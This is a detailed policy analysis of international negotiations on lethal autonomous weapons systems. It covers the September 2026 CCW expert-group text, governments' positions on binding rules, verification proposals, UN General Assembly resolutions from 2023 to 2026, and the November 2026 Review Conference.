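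Governments still diluted the text. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. At least some of these deletions must have come after Thursday morning, when the chair told delegations that he was keeping the paragraph with the disputed technical concepts because it mattered to so many of them. He said he had added clarifications for those who objected that IHL did not define the terms.

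Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on weakening the text. Others gave similar accounts. Austria told the preparatory committee a week later that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility, including on human judgement, and quotes the head of Stop Killer Robots, who said the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". None of these accounts establishes which government demanded which deletion.

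Dropping predictability and explainability probably weakened human control the most, because they closely matched the first of Roff and Moyes's four elements. According to the chair's summary, the adopted text still requires that it be possible to understand how LAWS will be used and what they are likely to do in various situations. The chair had preferred this wording because it is difficult to guarantee that anyone understands. A manufacturer could therefore meet the requirement by supplying a manual, even if no operator has read it.

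The references to design and development matter because engineers decide much about how a weapon can be controlled before it reaches a soldier. They decide whether it has a radio link, what its screen shows and whether it records why it selected a target. These features are hard to add just before an attack. According to the chair, the adopted text does contain measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle, so it at least partly covers the period before use. The loss of the ethical reference had less practical effect, since "due regard" would have been easy to satisfy, but it left less support in the text for the argument that some attacks are wrong even if they are lawful.

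The adopted report is dated 4 September, although the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September. That Friday afternoon, the chair had proposed that delegations "stop the clock" and meet again at 7.30 p.m. Diplomats do this to keep a meeting formally within its last day when it runs past midnight. The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue its work.

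### What Türkiye put on record

Before that last suspension, Türkiye explained the understanding on which it would join the consensus. Its statement, also taken from an unofficial United Nations transcript, shows that a government could join the consensus while believing it was agreeing to very little.

Türkiye regarded the text as a "technical reference" and declared that the elements created no new legal obligations and did not change existing ones. In its view, "must" referred only to duties that a state already had. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it did not accept that the paragraph on legal reviews gave it the protocol's duty to review new weapons. Nor did it accept that these paragraphs reflected customary law, which would bind states regardless of the treaties they have joined.

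Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no new standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It understood the clause on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human had authorised earlier. It added that the text did not restrict legitimate research and industry or require anyone to share source code or training data.

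The chair promised to put Türkiye's statement on record and asked whether anyone else wished to speak on the issue, but nobody did. Their silence does not mean they agreed, because the delegates were tired and still had a report to finish. One government's interpretation also does not bind the others. But Türkiye could cite its statement if somebody later claimed that the consensus of September 2026 had created a duty of human control.

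The ICRC, which wants a treaty, partly shares Türkiye's reading. It had told the same meeting that control over a weapon's effects was not a new standard and that the law did not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. The two differ about how much existing law already demands. The ICRC holds that a commander who cannot anticipate and limit the effects of a two-hour search over a town is already breaking the law, and that the measures in the text are the least the commander must be able to do. Türkiye accepted the same measures but did not concede that they added to its obligations. Russia went further at the preparatory committee, calling human control an important element of compliance with IHL but saying that each state should decide its forms and methods.

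## Why do some governments oppose binding rules?

Russia and Türkiye could join the consensus of September 2026 because the text was not binding. The governments that accepted it still disagree about whether to write a binding treaty. The opponents include several of the states most likely to build autonomous weapons, though they don't all object to the same thing.

### Where governments stand

The United States has opposed a treaty for years. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument", and that year it promoted a non-binding declaration on military AI instead. In March 2026 US delegates refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) from the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US Military Academy.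 Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that many delegations considered the US phrase too weak.

The United States does not object to detailed texts in themselves. According to Reaching Critical Will, it and ten other states, including the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, submitted draft articles on prohibitions and other measures in 2025. In September 2026 the US delegation praised the agreed elements and asked for a multi-year mandate, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law.

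Russia is more firmly opposed to binding rules. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) lists the measures that Russia says can keep humans responsible: fail-safes, limits on targets, area and time, realistic testing, operator training, and the technical capacity to intervene or deactivate the weapon. Much of this list resembles the rolling text, and Russia objects less to the measures than to letting other governments set a standard for them.

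Israel told the preparatory meeting in September that the agreed elements left open what kind of document might follow. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the arms producers that opposed binding rules in November. India wanted the expert group to keep deliberating and to compare how states apply the agreed elements. India also warned against stigmatising new technology and against parallel sets of rules, according to the United Nations transcript.

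Türkiye did not speak in that debate. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying a Guardian report in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, lists Türkiye, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement in November.

China supports a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, an off switch would exempt it from the ban. Few commanders would want a weapon that met the full description. In September 2026, China said only that it supported the continuous development of rules and wanted a mutually acceptable mandate.

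### How the count of supporters was made

Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots, counted 76 states that had said by 4 September 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). It counts statements that governments make alone or in groups.

The count began with a joint statement by 42 countries in September 2025. Two months later, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 42 CCW parties and two observers, Kiribati and Thailand, calling the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The two lists overlapped almost completely and together contained 46 states. Another 26 joined in March 2026, partly through a statement by the African parties, and four more when Brazil read an updated statement at the final session.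 Of the resulting 76 states, 70 are parties to the CCW, or 55% of its 128 parties.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains how a majority can start negotiations under Article 8 of the convention. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the others for their views. If a majority of at least 65 agrees, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state. Supporters nominally have enough votes, but a government that signed a group statement might still say no to the Secretary-General, especially if the major military powers were likely to stay away.

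The 76 states endorsed drafts that were under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the last cuts. Brazil, Norway, Ireland and Mexico have since said that even the weakened text is a good enough starting point, but some of the 76 have not repeated their support.

A state can be ready to negotiate "an instrument" without wanting a treaty. France and Germany signed the 2025 paper, although the Guardian later placed them among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. The Lieber Institute describes the group of over 70 states as supporters of a binding standard of human control, which goes further than the statements did. In a separate, older count, Automated Decision Research found 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in general.

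Opponents are more prominent in meetings than in these totals. Twenty-six countries spoke at least five times each in March 2026. Thirteen of them supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

### Is existing law enough?

The United States argues that IHL already requires human judgement in distinguishing soldiers from civilians, assessing proportionality and taking precautions. Russia adds that the law makes commanders responsible for their subordinates and requires states to review new weapons before using them. They are right that existing law prohibits attacking civilians with an autonomous weapon.

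Governments agree on these principles but not on what they require. The United States itself told the September meeting that the expert group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to LAWS, and when a state must review a modified weapon. Austria warned against leaving such questions to "a myriad of national approaches". According to Varella, Pakistan argued in March that delegates should judge a safeguard by whether it meets the challenges of this century, not by whether its wording already appears in IHL.

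The United States can reply that non-binding guidance would also answer these questions. It would if governments followed it, but a flexible standard gives them plenty of room to interpret it. The Lieber Institute cites Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender, a system that recommended people as targets and whose operators often spent only twenty seconds on each name. At that speed, one person could approve 180 targets in an hour. Lavender is outside the scope of the talks, but the case shows that without an agreed minimum, a government could call even such brief reviews "appropriate" human judgement.

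### Is it too early to write rules?

India argues that the technology is changing quickly and that rules should not impede legitimate research. Singapore calls a binding treaty the "gold standard" but warns that a premature treaty would not meet that standard. Russia complained in 2024 that the subject was hard to discuss because international law had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems.

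Russia's complaint is much weaker now that the expert group has agreed on a characterisation of LAWS, which it did in September 2026. Disputes about the wording remain, but the United States called it flexible and clear. The main proposals also do not depend on how a weapon's software works. A rule requiring that a commander be able to limit where and for how long a weapon operates would apply equally to a landmine, a radar-seeking munition and a swarm running on some future kind of AI.

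The objection is stronger against rules that set a fixed amount of human involvement. In an example from the Lieber Institute, a defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city. A treaty that required the same supervision for both would probably set the wrong level for one of them. Negotiators could avoid this by making a few general duties binding and leaving the details to guidelines that are easier to revise. Norway and Switzerland said in September that they were open to such a combination.

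Delay also gives governments more reason to resist a limit, because armies keep buying weapons, training crews and writing tactics around them while the talks continue. In den Bosch, the expert group's chair, told Reuters in March that waiting could mean "you're too late".

### Would autonomy spare civilians?

The US delegation argued in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) that one of the main challenges was how to use the new technology to achieve humanitarian benefits. It cited one of the expert group's own guiding principles, that such technology can help armies comply with international humanitarian law. Russia claims that well-designed autonomous weapons would be more precise, combine data from more sensors and not suffer from fatigue or stress.

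In the Lieber Institute's article on Russia, Gerald Mako answers with figures from Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than in 2024. He concludes that AI-assisted drones have worsened compliance with the law.

His figures support a narrower conclusion. People steer most short-range drones, and Mako describes Russian operators who used live video to hunt civilians. Those operators had almost complete control over their weapons, so the deaths are weak evidence of whether software would choose targets better or worse than a careful soldier. They show that precise weapons spare civilians only if the people using them want to. This weakens Russia's claim but does not settle the general question.

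A treaty on the two-tier model would still permit most of the useful technology, such as a missile defence system that protects a town or a munition that recognises a tank more reliably than a tired gunner does. The claim about civilian lives therefore matters mainly where the treaty would ban something outright, as the Red Cross proposes for weapons that target people.

### Does jamming make autonomy necessary?

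A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, and both sides in Ukraine jam such links heavily. If the link fails, the pilot cannot see the target or steer. The obvious remedy is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. Mother Jones reports that software takes control of many drones in Ukraine for the last 500 metres, which would take 20 seconds at 25 metres per second.

This is a good argument for automatic guidance, but it doesn't show that software should choose the target. A pilot who can still see a vehicle from 500 metres away can mark it before the link fails, and the drone then only has to follow it. The rules under discussion would allow such a drone, because a person selected the target.

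Pilots can also get around jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without a radio signal and lets the operator abort until the end. The Lieber Institute describes Russian drones of this kind reaching the outskirts of Kharkiv in February 2026. The cable limits the drone's range, though, and may snag or break.

The military need is greatest when a weapon has to search for a moving target far beyond any cable or reliable link, as with the munition that searches 100 square kilometres for mobile radars. An army that could not use such weapons at all would lose something important. But the Red Cross's proposals would allow them against military objects in places without civilians, so the disagreement is about using them over towns or against people, and jamming does not make a town easier to assess before launch.

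### Would rivals cheat?

The United States regularly argues that fixed standards of control would weaken its forces against adversaries who face no such limits. Breaking Defense summarised the American fear in 2023 as a treaty that would hobble only the countries that complied. Singapore argued in September that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of making these weapons.

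Singapore's concern is a reason to make the rules acceptable to the major powers, and perhaps to delay the treaty's entry into force until enough of them have joined. Inspectors cannot do anything about a state that stays outside the treaty. The objection that a member state might cheat is separate, and its strength depends on whether anyone could detect the cheating.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, explain why compliance with a ban would be hard to verify. A ban on every armed vehicle without a crew would be simple to check, because inspectors could see that a machine had no room for a pilot. A ban that allows remote control but forbids autonomous attack would be much harder to check. A drone that already tracks and ranks targets and waits for a "go"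 signal might need only a software switch to attack without one, while other armed drones might need a new program.

An inspector who opened the drone would therefore learn very little. The small computer that investigators found in Russian drones in Ukraine is on general sale, and the same model could run navigation software or a program that picks targets. Checking the software would hardly help either. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's code contains no autonomous option, and they expect armed forces to refuse such an intrusive search. If an inspection did find no such option, the finding would be valid only until the next software update.

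### Sealed records of human orders

Gubrud and Altmann propose verifying human control of each attack instead of inspecting the weapon. Their treaty would require a person to select every target and order every engagement, with exceptions for some defences against incoming projectiles. Each state would keep evidence of those orders that it could not later change without detection.

The evidence comes from the operator's console, which records the video and other data on the screen, the commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the responsible commander each have a physical key containing an identity code, and the weapon doesn't work without the keys. The state keeps the part of the recording from just before and during the order to attack as the official record.

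A device next to the console then calculates a short code, called a "hash", from that record and stores it with the exact time of the order. If anyone later changes even one bit of the recording, its hash will no longer match the stored one. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash, so a state can hand over the hash without revealing military secrets. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open for everyone to examine.

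A second glass box on the drone records when the weapon fires. The console sends its code to this box over the radio link immediately afterwards, which shows that the drone and the console were in contact. Inspectors from an international treaty organisation visit periodically to check that the boxes work and collect the codes.

Suppose a drone fires a missile at a lorry and another state alleges that no human gave the order. The treaty organisation asks for the record, recalculates its hash and compares the result with the code it already holds. If the record shows that the console registered the order at 14:03:07, a launch at 14:03:09 is consistent with a human command, while a launch at 14:03:05 came two seconds before the order.

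A matching record would be fairly strong evidence that someone at a registered console gave a command before the shot and that nobody edited the recording afterwards. A state could still stage a false recording, but it would have to do so during the attack, before the box sealed the code, and this would be difficult to keep up across hundreds of strikes.

The record could not prove that the operator had understood the target, because an officer who approved whatever the computer suggested would still produce a record with no faults. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this with a separate rule that commanders must have enough information to judge the target without relying on machine assessment, but a video of someone's hands cannot show what that person understood. They also admit that it is hard to prove who gave a command.

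The system also would not cover weapons that a state had never registered. Secret drones without glass boxes would leave no codes, so investigators would again have to examine wreckage. Wreckage sometimes helps, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, where the code was unencrypted, but a state trying to hide a violation would presumably encrypt the code.

Changes in warfare since 2013 have also made the scheme harder to use. The second glass box suits a vehicle that fires a missile and returns, but a one-way attack drone destroys the box when it explodes. If jamming cuts the link, the console's code never reaches the drone, and a lawful attack may look like an autonomous one. Fitting tamper-proof boxes to very large numbers of cheap drones would be expensive, and inspectors could hardly visit every unit that uses the drones.

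The scheme also assumes a stricter rule than any the expert group has agreed. Under the September 2026 elements, a weapon may select its own targets within limits, so the lack of a human order for a particular strike would not show a violation. However, a device could use the same technique to seal a record of the target profile, permitted area and time limit at launch. Investigators could compare this record with where and when the weapon struck, and so show that a commander had set limits and that the weapon had stayed within them. Lawyers would still have to judge whether the limits were sensible.

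Gubrud and Altmann also argue that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which is difficult to hide. In a later article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they expect inspections and national intelligence services to make cheating too risky. This is plausible for a large combat aircraft or a swarm of hundreds, but less so for a small drone, which an army can test in a field or in a war it is already fighting.

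### Newer ideas for verifying military AI

Recent proposals concentrate on computing power because large data centres are easier to find than software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for checks by several parties instead of the present reliance on self-verification. Its hypothesis is that computing power is more closely linked to certain risks in military AI than in AI generally. If research confirmed this, states could limit computing power and monitor compliance, somewhat as they monitor nuclear material.

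The idea may work for large models that plan operations or direct many weapons at once, but it would do little about a drone that recognises vehicles with a computer costing a few hundred dollars. Even according to the paper, some high-risk autonomous weapons would be inherently hard to verify. It presents early talks as a way to discourage states from developing them.

Cryptography might also show which software a machine had run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which deals with large-scale civilian AI, not weapons, cites an experiment on a language model with 13 billion parameters. Generating a proof for one run took 803 seconds on a powerful data-centre chip. The image recogniser in a drone is far smaller and would need less time, but a drone has less computing power to spare. The proof would cover only the program that ran, and the drone could have another in its memory.

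### Hard to verify is not the same as useless

States have accepted and mostly kept several weapons bans even though no inspectors verify compliance. Gubrud and Altmann mention the 1899 ban on bullets that expand in the body, and the CCW's bans on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions require states to report on their stocks and punish violations at home, and campaigners publish independent monitoring reports as an unofficial check.

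Other treaties are less reassuring. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls it "notoriously violated". The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has ever done so. Verification also can't stop a government that feels threatened from openly leaving a treaty. Reuters noted in March 2026 that European states had recently withdrawn from the mine ban because of the threat from Russia.

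Unverified bans seem to work best when the weapon offers little advantage and its use leaves visible evidence. Expanding bullets and blinding lasers meet both conditions, since they rarely decide a battle and doctors can recognise the injuries. Autonomous weapons may offer a large advantage, and a crater does not show whether a person or a program chose the target. This weakens the comparison with lasers that treaty supporters often make.

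A rule can change what states do even before anyone catches a violator. Military lawyers can refuse to approve a weapon, manufacturers lose export customers, and soldiers have grounds to disobey an order or report it. These pressures restrain governments with independent courts and a free press more than they restrain other governments, and the US government fears that imbalance. The answer to that fear has to be that some limits are worth accepting even if a rival breaks them.

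An army gives up little by renouncing weapons whose effects nobody can predict, because they endanger its own troops as well. It would give up more by accepting limits on how long and over what area a weapon can operate. Gubrud and Altmann thought the temptation to cheat would be greatest with weapons built to destroy major military equipment, perhaps in swarms, but the Red Cross would allow autonomous attacks on tanks and warships, which removes much of the reason to cheat there. The proposed ban on targeting people is the most vulnerable to cheating, because infantry are a constant target on any front line and an army could turn a permitted anti-vehicle drone into a forbidden one by loading a different target profile.

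## What have the General Assembly resolutions since 2023 changed?

Any party to the CCW can stop a decision in Geneva by objecting, but in the UN General Assembly each government has one vote out of 193. Supporters of new rules have therefore raised the subject there every autumn since 2023. The Assembly has adopted three resolutions, all titled "Lethal autonomous weapons systems", and a fourth text won 163 votes in October 2026.

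Governments vote on each text in the First Committee in the autumn and again in the full Assembly (the plenary), usually in December. A difference between the two counts may only mean that some delegates were absent. In 2023, votes in favour fell from 164 to 152 in seven weeks, mainly because ten fewer states voted. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Text | Main request | First Committee | Plenary | Voted against |
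| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 78/241 | Collect states' views | 164–5–8 (1 November 2023) | 152–4–11 (22 December 2023) | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 | Hold two days of consultations | 161–3–13 (5 November 2024) | 166–3–15 (2 December 2024) | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57 | Complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 (6 November 2025) | 164–6–7 (1 December 2025) | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
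| 2026 text | Negotiate rules | 163–5–9 (29 October 2026) | Unconfirmed | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The last column lists the opponents in the plenary, except for the 2026 text, where it lists those in the October vote.

### 2023: a request for opinions

In Resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly asked for very little. It stressed an urgent need to address the problems raised by autonomous weapons, "in particular through" the CCW's expert group. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, including on "the role of humans in the use of force", to invite contributions from the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry, and to report back a year later. The resolution did not mention a treaty or negotiations.

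According to the United Nations, the First Committee held 11 separate votes on parts of the draft resolution before approving the whole. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it in committee, and Niger then abstained in the plenary. According to the UN General Assembly's roll-call, the United States voted in favour, while China, Israel, Türkiye and North Korea were among those that abstained.

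The Secretary-General's report, issued on 1 July 2024, summarised what governments had written about definitions, dangers, possible benefits and next steps, "without prejudice to their individual positions", and ended with his own conclusions. WFUNA (2025), a federation of associations that support the UN, reprinted it in a study guide. The report committed no government to anything. Its main use was to give the states outside the CCW, roughly a third of the UN's members, an official way to state their views on a subject that others had been discussing without them for a decade.

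Both sides could find support in the submissions. In December 2024, the Assembly noted a "broadly shared view" among them that governments must act with the utmost urgency. But it added that they should do so in particular through the expert group, as opponents of talks in New York wanted.

### 2024: two days in New York

Austria and 27 co-sponsors put forward the second resolution, 79/62, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). In it, the Assembly convened two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states, international organisations, the Red Cross and civil society. It also called on the expert group to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025".

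The resolution noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to "urgently conclude negotiations" on a binding instrument. In UN drafting, noting a call is weaker than supporting it, and the resolution did not itself ask anyone to negotiate. It also avoided setting up a rival to the Geneva talks. The consultations were to support the expert group's mandate and, if possible, take place after one of its meetings, and the group's chair was to brief the participants. *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (Minor 2024), an article for Article 36, attributes the two-day limit on the consultations to "a concerted push" by states that opposed discussions outside the CCW.

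The plenary vote was 166 to 3, with the most votes in favour so far, but abstentions rose from 11 to 15. The list of abstainers in Human Rights Watch (2024) shows several changes since the first roll-call in 2023. India went from opposing to abstaining, and North Korea from abstaining to opposing. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine went from voting yes to abstaining.

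Apart from Nicaragua, those seven are Ukraine and five countries that border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine. These six may have been reluctant to restrict weapons they might need for their own defence, though the vote record doesn't include reasons. Human Rights Watch says that many of the opponents and abstainers had been investing heavily in military AI.

### The consultations of May 2025

According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), 96 states attended the consultations in New York, more than the 73 CCW parties at the expert group in 2022. Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, welcomed those new to the process. In his speech, the text of which is the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he invited states outside the CCW to observe the group's meetings in Geneva or, "even better", to join the convention.

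Resolution 79/62 also widened the agenda by directing participants to points that the expert group might not yet have discussed in detail. Its preamble mentioned human rights law, international criminal law and the spread of autonomous weapons to non-state armed groups. Human rights law also covers policing in peacetime. A delegate in New York could therefore ask what would happen if a police force bought such weapons, and nobody could reply that the question was outside the forum's remit.

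That wider agenda had little visible effect on the Geneva text. In September 2026 the expert group still tied human judgement only to the law applicable in armed conflict. The consultations could not have prevented this, because their mandate was to improve states' understanding of the subject and they had no authority to draft rules.

Stop Killer Robots wanted states to meet again in New York and prepare a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026, but the Assembly did neither that autumn.

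### 2025: "with a view to future negotiations"

The UN General Assembly's Resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), called on the CCW's parties to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", and added "with a view to future negotiations". Earlier resolutions had mentioned negotiations only in the preamble, as something the Secretary-General wanted. Resolution 80/57 mentioned them in a numbered paragraph, where the Assembly makes its requests.

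The phrase still leaves open when the negotiations should start, where they should take place and whether the result should be binding. A government that wanted a political declaration could vote for it without contradicting its position.

In other respects the third resolution was weaker than the second. It dropped the reference to international criminal law and the target of finishing by the end of 2025, which the expert group was about to miss. The Assembly encouraged "further exchanges" without ordering any. The preamble now described the Secretary-General as calling on states "to commence" negotiations rather than urgently conclude them, and quoted his remark that the work in Geneva was moving in the right direction. The Assembly had become clearer about where the process should lead but had given up its own part in it. Stop Killer Robots called the resolution "a modest approach" and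 said it failed to reflect most states' wish to start negotiating a treaty.

The plenary approved it by 164 votes to 6, according to the UN press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States voted no, after voting for the first resolution and neither opposing nor abstaining on the second. Israel moved from abstaining to opposing. Burundi, a supporter in 2023, also voted no, and Argentina, which had voted for both earlier texts, abstained. India, Romania, Ukraine and the three Baltic states no longer opposed or abstained, so each either voted yes or did not vote.

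The American vote was part of a broader change of policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also switched from yes to no in 2025 on a separate resolution on military AI. The United States explained that vote by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The same objection probably motivated its vote on autonomous weapons, although resolution 80/57 set up no regime and left the work in a forum where the United States has a veto.

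### 2026: a call to negotiate

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a text urging governments to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, five voted against and nine abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the same numbers for and against, and the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* also gives 163 in favour.

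The 163 votes were almost certainly cast in the General Assembly's First Committee rather than in the plenary. Both newspapers place the vote in the General Assembly, which is true only in the broad sense that the committee is part of it. The date fits the committee's usual voting period, and *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (UA.News, 2026) notes that another of the committee's 2026 texts, on nuclear disarmament, was due to reach the plenary in early December. It is unclear whether the plenary had voted on the autonomous weapons text by then.

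It is also uncertain how strong the text is, because neither newspaper quotes its wording. A direct call to negotiate would be stronger than a request to complete the elements with later negotiations in mind, and a call for "rules" could still leave their legal status open.

Burundi was no longer among the opponents. China abstained, as it had in all three plenary votes. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in Excélsior, considers China's ambiguity calculated, since China says it would support a binding instrument once conditions have matured.

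Seven more states voted yes than in the committee a year earlier, but eight more states voted in total. In all seven recorded votes since 2023, in committee and in plenary, between 90% and 93% of the states that voted were in favour. The majority has therefore stayed about the same size since the first vote. The request it supports has changed from collecting opinions to opening negotiations, and the United States has left the majority.

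### Human control without the word "control"

The three adopted resolutions contain less about human control than the expert group's drafts. The first only listed "the role of humans in the use of force" as a subject for comment. In the second and third, the Assembly stressed the importance of that role "to ensure responsibility and accountability and for States to comply with international law". None contains the phrase "meaningful human control", or even the word "control".

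States can easily accept the phrase about the role of humans because it sets no minimum level of human involvement. A commander who launches a radar-hunting munition and cannot call it back has a role in the use of force, and so does the engineer who wrote its target profile. Israel and Portugal, which disagreed in Geneva about whether control must be human, could both accept the phrase.

The Assembly was more direct about nuclear weapons on the day it adopted resolution 80/57, when it also demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems used to command them. That text received only 118 votes, with 9 against and 44 abstentions, and France and the United Kingdom were among the opponents. Governments may have objected to other parts of it, such as its references to nuclear disarmament, so the result does not show how many votes the words "human control" alone would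 lose. But it does suggest why sponsors who wanted more than 160 votes kept the wording on autonomous weapons general.

### What the Assembly's votes can and cannot do

According to Computer Weekly, only the Security Council's resolutions are binding, and most UN resolutions serve to build consensus. A government that voted for all four General Assembly resolutions could still buy an autonomous weapon without breaking any commitment in them.

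The Assembly has more power over the UN itself. It can order the Secretary-General to write a report or organise a meeting, and it can open treaty negotiations by majority vote. It did that for nuclear weapons, and the resulting conference adopted a treaty banning them in 2017. By October 2025, 95 states had signed that treaty and 74 had become parties, according to the United Nations, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

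The Assembly cannot change the CCW's consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots hopes to assemble a majority of CCW parties under Article 8 of the convention, but the 163 votes do not count towards that majority because they were not replies to a specific written proposal, and some came from states that are not parties.

The General Assembly votes put objections on record. States don't vote in the Geneva talks, so it can be unclear who wanted a paragraph deleted, whereas a roll-call vote in New York shows every state that voted against a resolution. But all states' votes count equally, so a very large majority that lacks the United States, Russia, China and Israel is better evidence of world opinion than of what the leading arms producers will do.

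### Does New York help Geneva or compete with it?

Supporters of the resolutions see them as a way to pressure the CCW. After the first resolution, Human Rights Watch (2024) urged countries that had voted for it to promote negotiations on a treaty. Minor expected the consultations to build momentum towards a treaty because they would bring in the broadest range of states. In *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare likewise described them as an attempt to move slow talks forward.

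Others object that the talks in New York duplicate those in Geneva. A small foreign ministry may not be able to send specialists to both. India has also warned against parallel sets of rules. If the two forums produced them, governments could choose the less strict set.

The General Assembly has duplicated little of the CCW's work so far. The New York consultations lasted only two days and produced no competing draft. Duplication would become a serious objection if the Assembly opened its own treaty talks while the CCW was still working on an instrument.

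There is also little evidence that the General Assembly has put effective pressure on the CCW talks in Geneva. The expert group finished eight months after the Assembly's preferred date, and a few governments weakened the group's text even though 164 states had voted for resolution 80/57. About three weeks after 163 states had backed a call to negotiate, the CCW's parties still did not commit to a binding treaty.

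## What did the November 2026 Review Conference decide?

The CCW's parties told the expert group to write an instrument on LAWS by 2028, but left open whether it will be legally binding. They agreed on this at about 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to NPR, after a week in which they never adopted an agenda.

### Competing proposals

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article that draws on the working papers and the final document, reports that the United States argued for a non-binding document in a paper dated 4 November. The United States said that governments could apply such a document immediately, without ratification, and revise it as technology changed, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS. Its plan would have given the expert group five years, with a first version of the document due by the end of 2029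 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama replied on 13 November with a plan to negotiate a new protocol within a year. They wanted the group to settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations instead of debating them all again first. A third proposal also called for a protocol but allowed two years to negotiate it. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a two-year plan of this kind early in the week, and that about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

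| Plan | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Two-year proposal | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

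The parties adopted the deadline from the two-year proposal and the number of meeting days from the American one. The expert group will therefore have 20 days to write an instrument, although it needed 30 to agree on the elements alone.

### A conference without an agenda

On Monday 16 November Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. The objection blocked the agenda and stopped the formal proceedings before noon, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Six hours later the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, was still looking for a solution. The Russian representative assured him of Russia's "full, positive and constructive support".

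Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. They offered no direct evidence of that motive, but the objection did exclude many of Russia's critics, because delegations continued talking informally in closed meetings. Antena 3 reported that on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of several states that are not parties to the convention.

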